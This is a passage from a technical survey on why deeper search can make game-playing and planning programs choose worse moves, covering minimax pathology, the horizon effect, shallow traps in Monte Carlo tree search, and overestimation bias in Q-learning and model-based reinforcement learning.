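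In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined these lines of work by varying three properties of artificial trees: the number of moves per position, local similarity (how similar nearby positions are), and granularity (the number of distinct scores the evaluator can give). Pathology was more common and more severe with many moves, low similarity and few distinct scores. These factors interact. Each level of minimax discards high and low values, so an evaluator with few distinct scores is soon left with only one or two, which produces ties. More moves per position speed this up. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study also treats two of the older explanations (early exact scores, and games in which different move orders reach the same position) as special cases of local similarity.

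Nau and colleagues also tested real games and found pathological situations in all of them. In two chess endgames, 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological, although searching deeper helped overall. They also tested a modified version of Kalah, an African game in which players sow seeds into pits, with a fixed number of moves and no extra turns. This version was pathological throughout when it had enough moves per position.

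These results partly support Pearl's 1983 warning that minimax amplifies errors even in ordinary games and that other processes mask the damage. The masking is evidently strong in chess, where a program can gain 250 Elo points by searching one level deeper and still choose worse moves in some positions.

Deeper search can also improve the choice of move while making the backed-up scores less accurate, as Aleksander Sadikov and colleagues found in the endgame of king and rook against king. The evaluator's bias was similar across the leaves of the search tree, so it left the ranking of moves intact, as with the value function that scored every leaf 0.3 too high.

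### Backups that allow for error

If minimax amplifies errors because it treats estimates as exact values, a different backup rule might avoid the problem. Pearl proposed the product rule, which treats scores as independent probabilities that the program will win. Where the opponent moves, the rule multiplies the program's chances of winning after each reply, because the program must be able to beat all of them. Where the program moves, the rule multiplies the program's chances of losing after each move and subtracts the product from 1. Unlike a maximum or minimum, this calculation uses every score and rarely produces ties.

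In the table for 13-move games, the product rule raised accuracy at depth 11 from 52.1 to 67.7 per cent. However, it brought few extra wins. Nau played the two methods against each other in 3,200 ten-move games at each depth, and the product rule never won more than 54.0 per cent of them with the plain count as evaluator. It was much more accurate at only a few points in each game, and a player who exploits an opponent's mistake can still lose by making one later.

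Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, looked for the positions in a game tree where searching increases error. With two moves per position and an evaluator that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, searching one level cuts the error rate to 1 per cent if both moves win and raises it to 19 per cent if both lose, as calculated earlier. If one move wins and the other loses, the rate is 9 per cent, because the search is wrong only when the evaluator misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly. Searching therefore increases error only where every move loses. Any game that either player can lose must contain such positions, so Wilson and colleagues expect local pathologies in every interesting game. These need not make the whole search less accurate, because searching another level below the losing moves may reduce the error again.

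Their algorithm, error-minimizing minimax, carries an estimated error up the tree along with each value. It also applies the evaluator directly to positions inside the tree, and at each one keeps the searched value or the direct value, whichever has the smaller estimated error. Suppose the evaluator is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the program can play A or B. After A, both of the opponent's replies look won for the program, so search rates A a win with a 19 per cent chance of error. The evaluator also rates A a win, with a 10 per cent chance of error, so the algorithm keeps the evaluator's value. After B, only one of the two replies looks lost for the program, so search rates B a loss with a 9 per cent chance of error. The algorithm therefore rates the root a win, which is wrong only if A and B are both losses. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1 per cent. Ordinary minimax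 would use the searched value for A and have a 17.3 per cent chance of error at the root, compared with 10 per cent without search.

Zuckerman and colleagues found that the algorithm made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7 in board-splitting games of 11 moves, with an artificial evaluator that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In the modified version of Kalah, it also beat minimax at every depth they tried, across 10,000 random starting boards for each depth, though they found the error rate to use by trial and error.

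The algorithm has two serious weaknesses. It relies on errors being independent, but an evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the ones that follow from it. It also has to visit every branch to compute the errors. Minimax programs normally use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that can't affect the result, which lets them search much deeper in the same time. In a game like chess, where depth usually helps, giving up pruning would weaken play more than avoiding occasional pathology would improve it.

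### Pathology without an opponent

A planner with no opponent can also choose worse moves by searching deeper. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) mentions that Vadim Bulitko found this pathology in the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, when a trained neural network estimated the distance to the solution. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a later figure, that 19.7 per cent of positions in the puzzle are pathological.

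Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much* (2008), ran a larger test on five maps from a commercial computer game. A character had to walk to a goal 90 to 100 steps away, looking between 1 and 10 steps ahead and estimating the remaining distance as if there were no obstacles. In 92.8 per cent of 1,000 problems, at least one increase in search depth made the path longer. But when they placed the character at individual points and checked only its next move, 3.9 per cent of the points were pathological.

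Most of the pathology therefore came from how the algorithm used its searches over a whole journey. After looking d steps ahead, the character walked all d steps before searching again, so it searched less often when it searched deeper. Searching after every step cut the share of pathological problems from 92.8 to 39.8 per cent. The character also corrected its distance estimates as it walked, and shallow searches benefited more from these corrections because they revisited the same places more often.

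Selection bias also contributed. An estimate that ignores obstacles is never too long, so the planner tends to pick points where the estimate is far too short, and a deeper search gives it more such points to choose from. Luštrek and Bulitko tested this by reversing the sign of every error, so that the estimates were equally inaccurate but always too long. The share of pathological problems fell only to 86.2 per cent, and severe cases became more common, but the paths were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter. The test shows which direction of error does less harm, but reversing the errors requires knowing the true distances, so it doesn't show how to build a better estimate.

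### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

In 2018, Zuckerman and colleagues still knew of no research on pathology in MCTS. There was some reason to expect it, because MCTS averages include the results of moves that a sensible player would never choose. Nguyen and Ramanujan published the first study in 2024.

Generating the trees from the root down gave games of any size whose true values were known without searching. Every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability κ, the critical rate. At κ = 0 every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at κ = 1 only one does. The rate is the same for both players.

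To compare the model with chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled about 20,000 positions in each of several ways and used deep searches by the chess engine Stockfish to approximate the true results. The critical rate, the share of alternatives to the best move that change the result, was above 0.9 in 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. After 36 moves (18 by each player), it was either below 0.1 or above 0.9 in most positions. Chess therefore seems to contain large regions where few alternatives to the best move change the result and large regions where most do, although real critical rates vary within a game and the model holds κ fixed.

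The evaluator was also based on Stockfish. It scored each won or lost position in an artificial game by drawing at random from the scores that Stockfish gives, without searching, to chess positions with the same outcome. Nguyen and Ramanujan ran UCT on games 50 moves deep with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations, using 500 games per setting, and compared its decision accuracy with its accuracy after 10 iterations.

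At κ = 1, accuracy fell with more search for every number of moves per position, version of the evaluator and exploration constant c tested. At κ = 0.9, pathology was clearest with many moves per position and a large c, which spreads simulations more evenly. At κ = 0.5, it almost vanished. The result at κ = 1 also held in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep and with scores taken from an Othello program. Minimax with alpha-beta pruning was also pathological in these games, particularly when κ was 0.7 or higher. Oddly, UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's board-splitting game, though the games were small because the whole tree had to fit in memory.

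Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can be pathological even if the evaluator returns the true value of every position. At κ = 1, this happens with a budget of N iterations whenever c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)). When c is this large, the exploration bonus outweighs the scores, and the search fills the tree level by level. Each move's value then becomes the average of all the true values beneath it, which is the share of those positions that are won for the program.

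These shares converge. With two moves per position and κ = 1, their formulas give the following shares below a winning move and a losing move at the root.

| Further moves | Won positions below the winning move | Won positions below the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
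| 5 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The difference halves with each level while the number of positions doubles, so the deepest levels dominate the average but provide almost no information about which move is better. After ten complete levels, the winning move leads by only 0.01. In a larger search that stops partway through a level, the lead can easily be smaller than the effect of which positions the search visited first. Minimax with the same perfect evaluator would choose correctly at any depth, because its error at the root can't exceed the largest error at a leaf. In this case, the tree's structure and the averaging backup alone cause the pathology.

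For a budget of 1,000 iterations, the theorem requires c to be about 8,500, whereas values near 1 are common in practice. The experiments matter more here because pathology appeared at much smaller values of c. When Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT the true values, it still became pathological, but only with strong exploration. Other researchers had recommended more exploration as a remedy for UCT's failures, but in these games more exploration makes them worse.

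Nguyen and Ramanujan left testing MCTS in real games to future work, so the chess measurements show that the conditions for pathology exist in chess, but don't establish that MCTS chooses worse moves there when it searches more. They recommend that anyone using UCT in a new domain first plot decision accuracy against the search budget. A single test at a large budget would not reveal the problem, because in their games UCT could choose well with 100 iterations and worse with 10,000.

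## The horizon effect and short traps the search misses

A search can also go wrong when a decisive event lies just beyond the search depth, because the evaluator scores a position in which that event has not happened yet. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this error the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the evaluator and the rule that ends the search.

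### A bishop that cannot escape

Suppose a program playing White looks two plies ahead, at its own move and Black's reply, and then counts material, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. Black is about to capture White's bishop, which cannot escape. White also has two pawns that can advance to attack Black's queen. Each time White advances one, Black has to capture it before returning to the bishop.

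| White's plan | Score at two plies | Score at four plies | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a quiet move | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Give up one pawn first | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Give up both pawns first | −1 | −2 | −5 |

At two plies, the program gives up a pawn and scores the bishop as saved. On the next turn it gives up the other pawn for the same reason. It then loses the bishop anyway and ends up 5 points down instead of 3. At four plies, it still gives up the first pawn, because giving up both scores −2, and its search only reaches the loss of the bishop one turn later. It needs a six-ply search to let the bishop go straight away.

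The program selects a sacrifice because the quiet move's score accurately includes the loss of the bishop, while the sacrifices' scores are inflated by leaving it out. If every move's score left out the loss, the ranking of the moves would not change. Unlike the random errors behind ordinary selection bias, this error can be produced by the program itself when it inserts a delaying move.

Berliner (1974) reports in *Chess as Problem Solving* that he saw programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

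### Taking a gain too early

Berliner called this delaying behaviour the negative horizon effect. In the positive horizon effect, a program rushes to take a gain that is illusory or would have been larger later. In one of his examples, White wants a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A program that searches five plies exchanges a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and moves the knight on the fifth. The search ends before the pawn can drive the knight away, so the program makes exchanges it can't undo for an advantage that lasts one move.

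In another example, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-ply search advances it immediately, and Black gives up a knight to stop it. White has gained material but must now win with only a bishop and knight, which is difficult. Two preparatory bishop moves would have forced the pawn through without allowing that trade. The smaller gain was evaluated correctly, but the larger one lay beyond the search depth. Berliner did not blame tree search for such errors, because avoiding them requires knowing that a better version of a gain may be available later.

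### Quiescence search and extensions

The standard fix is quiescence search. According to Plaat's *Research & Re-Search* (1996), the program continues with captures at the depth limit until the position is quiet, which in chess usually means that no captures are available and neither king is in check. This stops a program from capturing a defended rook with its queen on the last ply and counting the rook as a gain.

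Quiescence search assumes that only captures can change the score abruptly. In Berliner's version of the trapped bishop, the move that makes its loss certain is a quiet pawn advance, so a search restricted to captures misses it. The side to move may also decline to capture and keep the current score. In the example with two spare pawns, the two-ply search ends on White's turn. White has nothing to capture, so the quiescence search stops at −1 without examining Black's next move.

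Kaindl points out that quietness depends on the evaluator as well as the position. He calls a position n-ply-quiescent if its score without search equals its minimax score from a full n-ply search. A pawn move that attacks two rooks makes a position unquiet for an evaluator that counts only material, but a better evaluator might already account for the fork.

Extensions search selected lines more deeply. Many programs extend the search when a king is in check, because the player then has few legal replies. Singular extensions search further after a move that shallow searches show to be much better than its alternatives. Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended each new best line by two plies to see whether its advantage lasted. This would expose the loss of the bishop if the player could delay it by sacrificing only one pawn, but a second pawn sacrifice would hide it again. Berliner likewise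 concluded that the method catches threats one move long but not longer ones.

Extensions also take search time away from other lines. Ken Thompson tried counting captures as half a ply in BELLE, so that lines with many captures were searched deeper, but reversed the change after several bad games. Kaindl explains that captures are often the quickest way to refute a bad move, and the change made each refutation take longer to search. Plaat adds that heavy use of extensions makes scores from different depths hard to compare and leaves too little search for moves that look unpromising at first.

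Deeper search reduces the problem because hiding a loss then takes more delaying moves. In the example, hiding the bishop's loss from a six-ply search would require sacrificing three pawns, which are worth as much as the bishop. Kaindl cites a later finding by Berliner that the effect seldom changes the chosen move when the search is deep enough. But delaying moves that sacrifice nothing can still hide a loss. In a 1992 passage quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Tony Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect of chess programs.

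Berliner's program, CAPS-II, had no fixed depth limit. It examined only a few moves per position and searched up to ten plies deep, while the best programs of the time reached five. It solved some long combinations but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have found.

### Shallow traps in Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS is similarly selective, so it can follow promising lines far ahead but miss a short refutation. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies positions where one available move is a trap, meaning it gives the opponent a short forced win. A minimax search of k + 1 plies is enough to find a level-k trap.

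Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined positions from 200 grandmaster games and found a shallow trap in roughly 12 per cent of those reached after 47 plies. In 200 games that mixed random moves with moves chosen by GNU Chess, the figure reached 15 per cent. They considered such traps very unlikely in Go, where the winner depends on territory across the whole board and games rarely end abruptly. They suggested that this helps explain why UCT had done well in Go but not in chess.

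They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needs to find each trap. Scores ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored close to −1. The table gives UCT's estimates for one position at each level.

| Trap level | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

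More search did not reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues next started UCT from the position after the trap move, so that every simulation examined it, and allowed UCT ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. The estimate for the level-3 trap fell quickly to −1, but the estimate for the level-5 trap stayed above −0.15. UCT found the level-7 trap in only some runs. It spent nearly 70 per cent of its time below the depth of the level-5 win, and nearly 95 per cent below that of the level-7 win.

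A rough calculation shows why a few extra plies matter so much. Suppose the opponent has 30 moves at each turn and only one of them keeps the forced win. A level-3 trap requires two correct moves by the opponent, so simulations that chose moves at random would follow the winning line once in 900 attempts. A level-5 trap requires three correct moves, which lowers the rate to once in 27,000. UCT uses the scores from earlier simulations to choose moves, but the right moves may not score better than the others until a simulation reaches the win. Even then, UCT averages the win with the results of other simulations, whereas minimax would immediately score the trap move as a loss.

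In all four positions, UCT still scored the trap below its best move, so it would have avoided the trap despite misjudging its value. Ramanujan and colleagues infer from the narrow margins that UCT would make milder mistakes over a whole game, such as losing a piece, but these measurements do not test that directly. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2011 study by Finnsson and Björnsson that found a similar weakness in artificial games with what they called optimistic moves. That weakness differs from the pathology in Nguyen and Ramanujan's critical win-loss games, where more search made UCT's choices worse.

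### What a learned value function changes

An evaluator that counts material gives a trapped bishop its full value until the opponent captures it. A learned value function predicts how the game will end, so it can lower the score as soon as the bishop is trapped, if similar positions usually led to defeat in its training games. More positions are then quiet in Kaindl's sense, and the search gains less by delaying the capture.

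The horizon effect can still occur wherever the network fails to recognize a loss, as sometimes happens in Go with large groups of stones. The network may even learn to overlook a refutation, because its training games record the results of particular players rather than of best play. If opponents in those games usually miss the winning reply, the network will learn to rate the position as good.

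*Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes how human games influenced CrazyAra, an AlphaZero-style program for crazyhouse, a form of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. CrazyAra learned from about 570,000 human games, 45 per cent of them played with one minute per player. People defend badly under attack and time pressure, and this affected the network's evaluations. Its developers observed that CrazyAra was more likely to lose through an unsound sacrifice or a missed tactic than through a gradual loss of material.

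The value network correctly predicted the winner from a randomly chosen position only about 69 per cent of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because players often failed to win from winning positions. A version trained on games played by the engine Stockfish, which contain fewer blunders, had a much smaller value error on its own test set.

### Moves that the policy prior hides

In AlphaZero-style programs, a tactical move also depends on the policy prior, the probability a network gives it before any search. The search takes the action with the highest value of

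Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

Here P(a) is the prior, and the other symbols mean the same as in UCT. A tiny prior makes the exploration bonus tiny. CrazyAra also starts every unvisited move at a Q of −1, the score of a certain loss.

CrazyAra's developers describe a position in which White is far ahead in material but faces two threats of checkmate. The only good defence begins with a knight sacrifice, after which White must find several more precise moves. The network gave the sacrifice a prior of 0.0000269, ranking it 53rd among 73 legal moves. The standard search never visited it in more than 10,000 simulations.

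With the settings in the paper, the bonus for this prior would be about 0.008 after 10,000 simulations, far too small to offset the starting score of −1. The move's total would reach 0, the score of an even position, after about 16 million simulations, which would take more than 13 hours at CrazyAra's speed of 330 evaluations per second on a laptop processor. For the test, however, the developers raised the prior of every move at the root by an equal amount. If they used CrazyAra's usual 25 per cent share for such exploration, the sacrifice's prior rose to about 0.0034, and its bonus would reach 1 after roughly 10,000 simulations.

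When the search first visited the sacrifice, the move's score was high, but it then fell because later simulations chose the wrong follow-up moves and lowered the average. With all the developers' modifications switched on, the search abandoned the sacrifice for another 8,000 simulations before finding the correct continuation, after which the move's score rose to about +0.6. An earlier version of CrazyAra permanently discarded some moves with very low priors. In games with long thinking times, this once removed the key defence against a checkmate.

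A stronger network can still undervalue such moves. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version of its policy network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports chess puzzles for which the network's second-to-last layer favoured the correct move but its final layer did not. The winning move in such puzzles is often a sacrifice.

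Flawed training targets could have caused the final layer to miss these moves, so the researchers ran Leela's training search on the puzzles. The correct move had the highest value at the root in 99.5 per cent of them, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in the network. With enough search, Leela found the missed moves, but it needed more search than when it took its prior from the second-to-last layer. Puzzles are designed to defy ordinary chess instincts, so these results are weak evidence of how often the problem affects normal games.

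CrazyAra's developers tried raising the priors of all checking moves, which led to the correct evaluation fastest in the knight example. Raising these priors works there because the sacrifice gives check, so it would not help with a quiet move with an equally low prior. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, added a more general remedy. In about 1 per cent of simulations, their program tries a different move at some point along the current best line, usually near the root. It leaves the results out of the averages above that point, because a random bad move would otherwise make a good line look worse.

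Their program also marks positions whose outcome it has proved and passes these results up the tree by minimax instead of averaging. A decisive reply is then no longer averaged with the other replies, but only after the search has found the whole forced line.

At five seconds per move, random exploration alone added about 100 Elo points in crazyhouse. All the changes together added about 310 in crazyhouse and 69 in chess, though these totals include the benefit of sharing results between different move orders that reach the same position.

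## Overestimation that builds up while a value function is trained

A planner that picks an overestimated leaf may make one poor decision, but it searches again from the next state. The overestimation lasts longer when the highest estimate is also used as a training target, because the value function then learns the overestimate, which raises later targets.

### The inflation of a single target

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, trains a Q-function. Q(s, a) estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When an action leads from s to s′ and yields reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

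r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The reward is real, but the second term comes from the Q-function's own estimates. Researchers call this way of learning bootstrapping.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much the maximum inflates the target. Suppose the m actions available in s′ all have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The probability that all m errors are below x is ((x + ε) / 2ε)^m. It follows that the largest error lies, on average, a fraction m/(m + 1) of the way from −ε to ε, so its mean is

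−ε + 2ε × m/(m + 1) = ε (m − 1)/(m + 1)

Discounting multiplies this overestimate by γ, so the target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With γ = 0.95, that is 0.78ε for ten actions (m = 10) and 0.32ε for two (m = 2).

The formula gives the largest possible average inflation. The average inflation is zero if the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε. Thrun and Schwartz expected the inflation to be close to the maximum in robot navigation, where many small movements lead to similarly good places, and much smaller in games with few good moves.

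Overestimation can occur even when the errors are not independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if all m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values add up to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This holds whatever caused the errors.

### How the inflation accumulates

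Before discounting, the inflation is c = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1). If the values in s′ are already too high by b, the next target is too high by γ(b + c). With ten actions and γ = 0.95, the inflation is 0.78ε after one round of updates, 3.5ε after five and 6.2ε after ten. It approaches γc/(1 − γ), which is 15.5ε here and 81ε at γ = 0.99. These figures assume that all actions are equally good everywhere and that the network makes new errors in every round, so real inflation is usually smaller.

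Thrun and Schwartz showed how this inflation can reverse the ranking of states. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, has five actions in each state, and makes errors of up to ε = 0.1, so that c = 0.067. If every update along the path adds this inflation, then at γ = 0.95 the values far from the goal approach 1.27. This exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent has no reason to approach it. They expect learning to fail in this case if γ exceeds 1/(1 + c) = 0.9375.

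Another test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best learning method, the robot failed completely at γ = 0.98. One type of neural network often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Random rewards can have the same effect without a neural network. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt applied Q-learning to roulette, with 170 bets and the option of walking away for $0. Almost every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that gave more weight to recent results reduced this to about $9.60, still far above the value of walking away. This differs from deliberate optimism about untried actions, because Q-learning had tried every bet many times.

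### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two Q-functions, A and B, and uses each piece of experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it updates A, the target is

r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

A selects the action and B evaluates it. An action may rank first in A because A overestimates it by chance, but B learned from different experience and is unlikely to have the same error.

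If all actions are equally good, the double estimate removes the bias. Otherwise it tends to underestimate, because A sometimes picks a worse action and B then gives that action's lower value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. The true maximum is 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76, which is slightly further off.

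Double Q-learning can still lead to better decisions. On a small grid with random rewards, van Hasselt found that Q-learning's and double Q-learning's estimates of the starting state's value were similarly far from the true value after 10,000 steps, but double Q-learning had learned a much better policy.

Van Hasselt and two DeepMind colleagues adapted the idea to DQN, DeepMind's program for learning Atari games from screen images. DQN already kept an older copy of its network to make training more stable. In Double DQN, the current network selects the action and the older copy evaluates it. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the overestimates grew. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7. Overestimation did not always matter,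 since DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating values.

The older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so Double DQN removes only part of the bias. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions that each evaluated the actions the other selected, as in the original Double Q-learning algorithm. When the two shared all but their final layer, they overestimated slightly less than Double DQN. Two fully separate networks mostly underestimated. Both versions outscored Double DQN across 57 Atari games, and the version with shared layers had the highest median score even though it still overestimated.

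### Taking the lower of two critics

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so an algorithm cannot compare every action. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy network, the actor, to choose actions that a Q-function, the critic, scores highly. This training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic overrates, which leads to overestimation much as taking a maximum does.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this bias arises under mild assumptions. They also compared the value estimates of DDPG, a leading algorithm at the time, with the actual returns from 1,000 episodes, and found that DDPG clearly overestimated on both simulated walking tasks they examined. Using an older copy of the critic, as Double DQN does, helped little because the actor changes slowly and the two copies remain too similar.

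Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

r + γ min( Q_1(s′, a′), Q_2(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the action the actor chooses. If the two critics have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the minimum of their estimates is 0.56 too low on average for any fixed action. This offsets some of the overestimation caused by the actor's choice. The reduction is larger where the critics' errors are larger, so training steers the actor toward states whose values the critics estimate more accurately.

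Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can overcorrect, leaving values too low. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation the lesser risk, because the actor avoids underestimated actions and so does not spread their errors to other states. But an agent that avoids a good action collects no evidence that it is good. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a later algorithm, WD3, that counters the underestimation by mixing the minimum of the two critics with their average.

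### When planning hides an error from training

Adding a planner can also prevent training from correcting the Q-function's overestimates. Suppose the Q-function overrates action a. The planner simulates a, finds that it is poor, and takes another action. The decision is correct, but the agent never experiences the result of a, so training on real experience does not lower the Q-function's estimate for a.

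Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, addressed this problem with an algorithm called SAVE. Before each move, SAVE runs MCTS, treating the Q-function's estimate for each action as the result of one earlier visit. The search produces a revised value for every action at the root, including the ones it rejects. SAVE stores these values with the real experience and trains the Q-function on both. To learn from the search, it converts the Q-function's values and the revised values into probabilities, then trains the Q-function to match the revised probabilities. The Q-function therefore learns how the actions compare without having to copy their exact values.

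Hamrick and colleagues tested SAVE on three tasks in which an agent stacks blocks to connect points or cover obstacles, with up to tens of thousands of possible actions per state. During training, the agent ran ten simulations per move. When it was trained without the search values as targets, the agent performed far worse once search was turned off, which suggests that its Q-function was poor. In two of the tasks, it also performed worse when it searched with more simulations than in training, because the search used the same poor Q-function to score leaves. When it was trained with the search values as targets, the agent earned higher rewards on all three tasks.

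SAVE used a perfect simulator in these experiments. With a learned dynamics model, a search could wrongly reject a good action and train the Q-function to reject it too. Hamrick and colleagues suggest giving search values less weight where the model is unreliable. SAVE also scores leaves with the maximum of the Q-function, so the source of selection bias remains.

### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, a widely used method for controlling simulated robots, has a similar problem. It plans a few steps ahead with a learned dynamics model, scores the final states with a Q-function, and replans after every action. The planner collects the training data, but the Q-function learns the value of a separate policy network, whose actions the robot seldom executes. Training the Q-function on the planner's choices instead would require a new search for each of the 256 examples in a typical batch.

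In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns that the policy network achieved. The estimates were 15 per cent too high for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions and 231 per cent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were 746 per cent too high in a sliding task and 2,159 per cent too high in a running task.

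Lin and colleagues illustrate the cause with a small graph that has two end states, one overrated. From one starting point, the planner finds enough real reward to choose the correct end state, so it never visits the overrated one, whose uncorrected value then misleads it from another starting point. An agent that followed its value function without planning would go straight to the overrated state and discover the error.

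Their remedy is to train the policy network to stay close to the planner's past actions, so that the Q-function evaluates actions it has data on. This reduced overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid tasks. On two tasks, a policy network that only imitated the planner did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from avoiding unfamiliar actions.

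In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of planning by adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an algorithm that normally acts without one. Performance fell in 16 of 17 tasks, although MR.Q's dynamics model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The Q-function now overestimated returns in nearly every task, even when the researchers compared its estimates with the planner's returns rather than the policy network's.

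Their solution, MRS.Q, takes the minimum of ten critics, both in training targets and when the planner scores final states. It also makes a few smaller changes. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are average returns divided by 1,000. The row for TD-MPC2 with ten critics shows TD-MPC2's score plus the improvement that Chang and colleagues report.

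| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2, minimum of ten critics | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates makes planning worthwhile for MR.Q on three of the four groups. When Chang and colleagues kept the minimum in training but used the critics' average in planning, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.33 on Gym and by 0.19 on the humanoid with hands. The planner was therefore exploiting overestimates that remained after training.

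Chang and colleagues argue that imitating the planner is a poor remedy because the planner's choices change quickly during training. The results in the rows based on TD-MPC2 are more mixed. Constraining the policy network helped more than using the minimum did on Gym and on the humanoid with hands, but it lowered scores on the other two groups, where using the minimum raised them slightly.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) combines several remedies in PL-MPC, an extension of TD-M(PC)². Following a 1993 suggestion by Thrun and Schwartz, its targets include up to three real rewards before the Q-function's estimate. PL-MPC also lowers the scores of final states on which the critics disagree, and gives more weight to imitating the planner's actions from successful episodes. It scored higher than TD-M(PC)² on 8 of 13 humanoid tasks. On the harder of two balancing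 tasks, the average return rose from 98 to 387, but with a standard deviation of 255 between training runs. In running, the average return fell from 852 to 658.

### When new experience repairs the error

New experience can correct an inflated value only if the agent tries the overrated action. Agents that follow their Q-function naturally try such actions, which van Hasselt notes can reduce overestimation in Q-learning. A planner can prevent this correction by steering the agent away from those actions, unless the agent sometimes explores or the search results also train the Q-function.

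Even trying the action may not correct the overestimate. In roulette, Q-learning tried every bet 100,000 times, but each target also included the inflated value of continuing to play. Experience corrects the error most reliably when real rewards make up most of the target, as they do near the end of an episode or when the target includes several of them.

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot test its value estimates by trying actions. Suppose that in some state the data contain only action A, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B never appears there, and the network estimates its value at 3. At γ = 0.95, Q-learning then gives an unrewarded step leading to this state a target of 2.85, when the data support only 0.95. More training on the same data reinforces the error, because the data contain no outcome for B. An online agent would take B and observe the result.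 Offline methods can keep the policy close to the recorded actions or penalize uncertain values, but they cannot determine whether B is better than A.

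## Planners that exploit errors in a learned dynamics model

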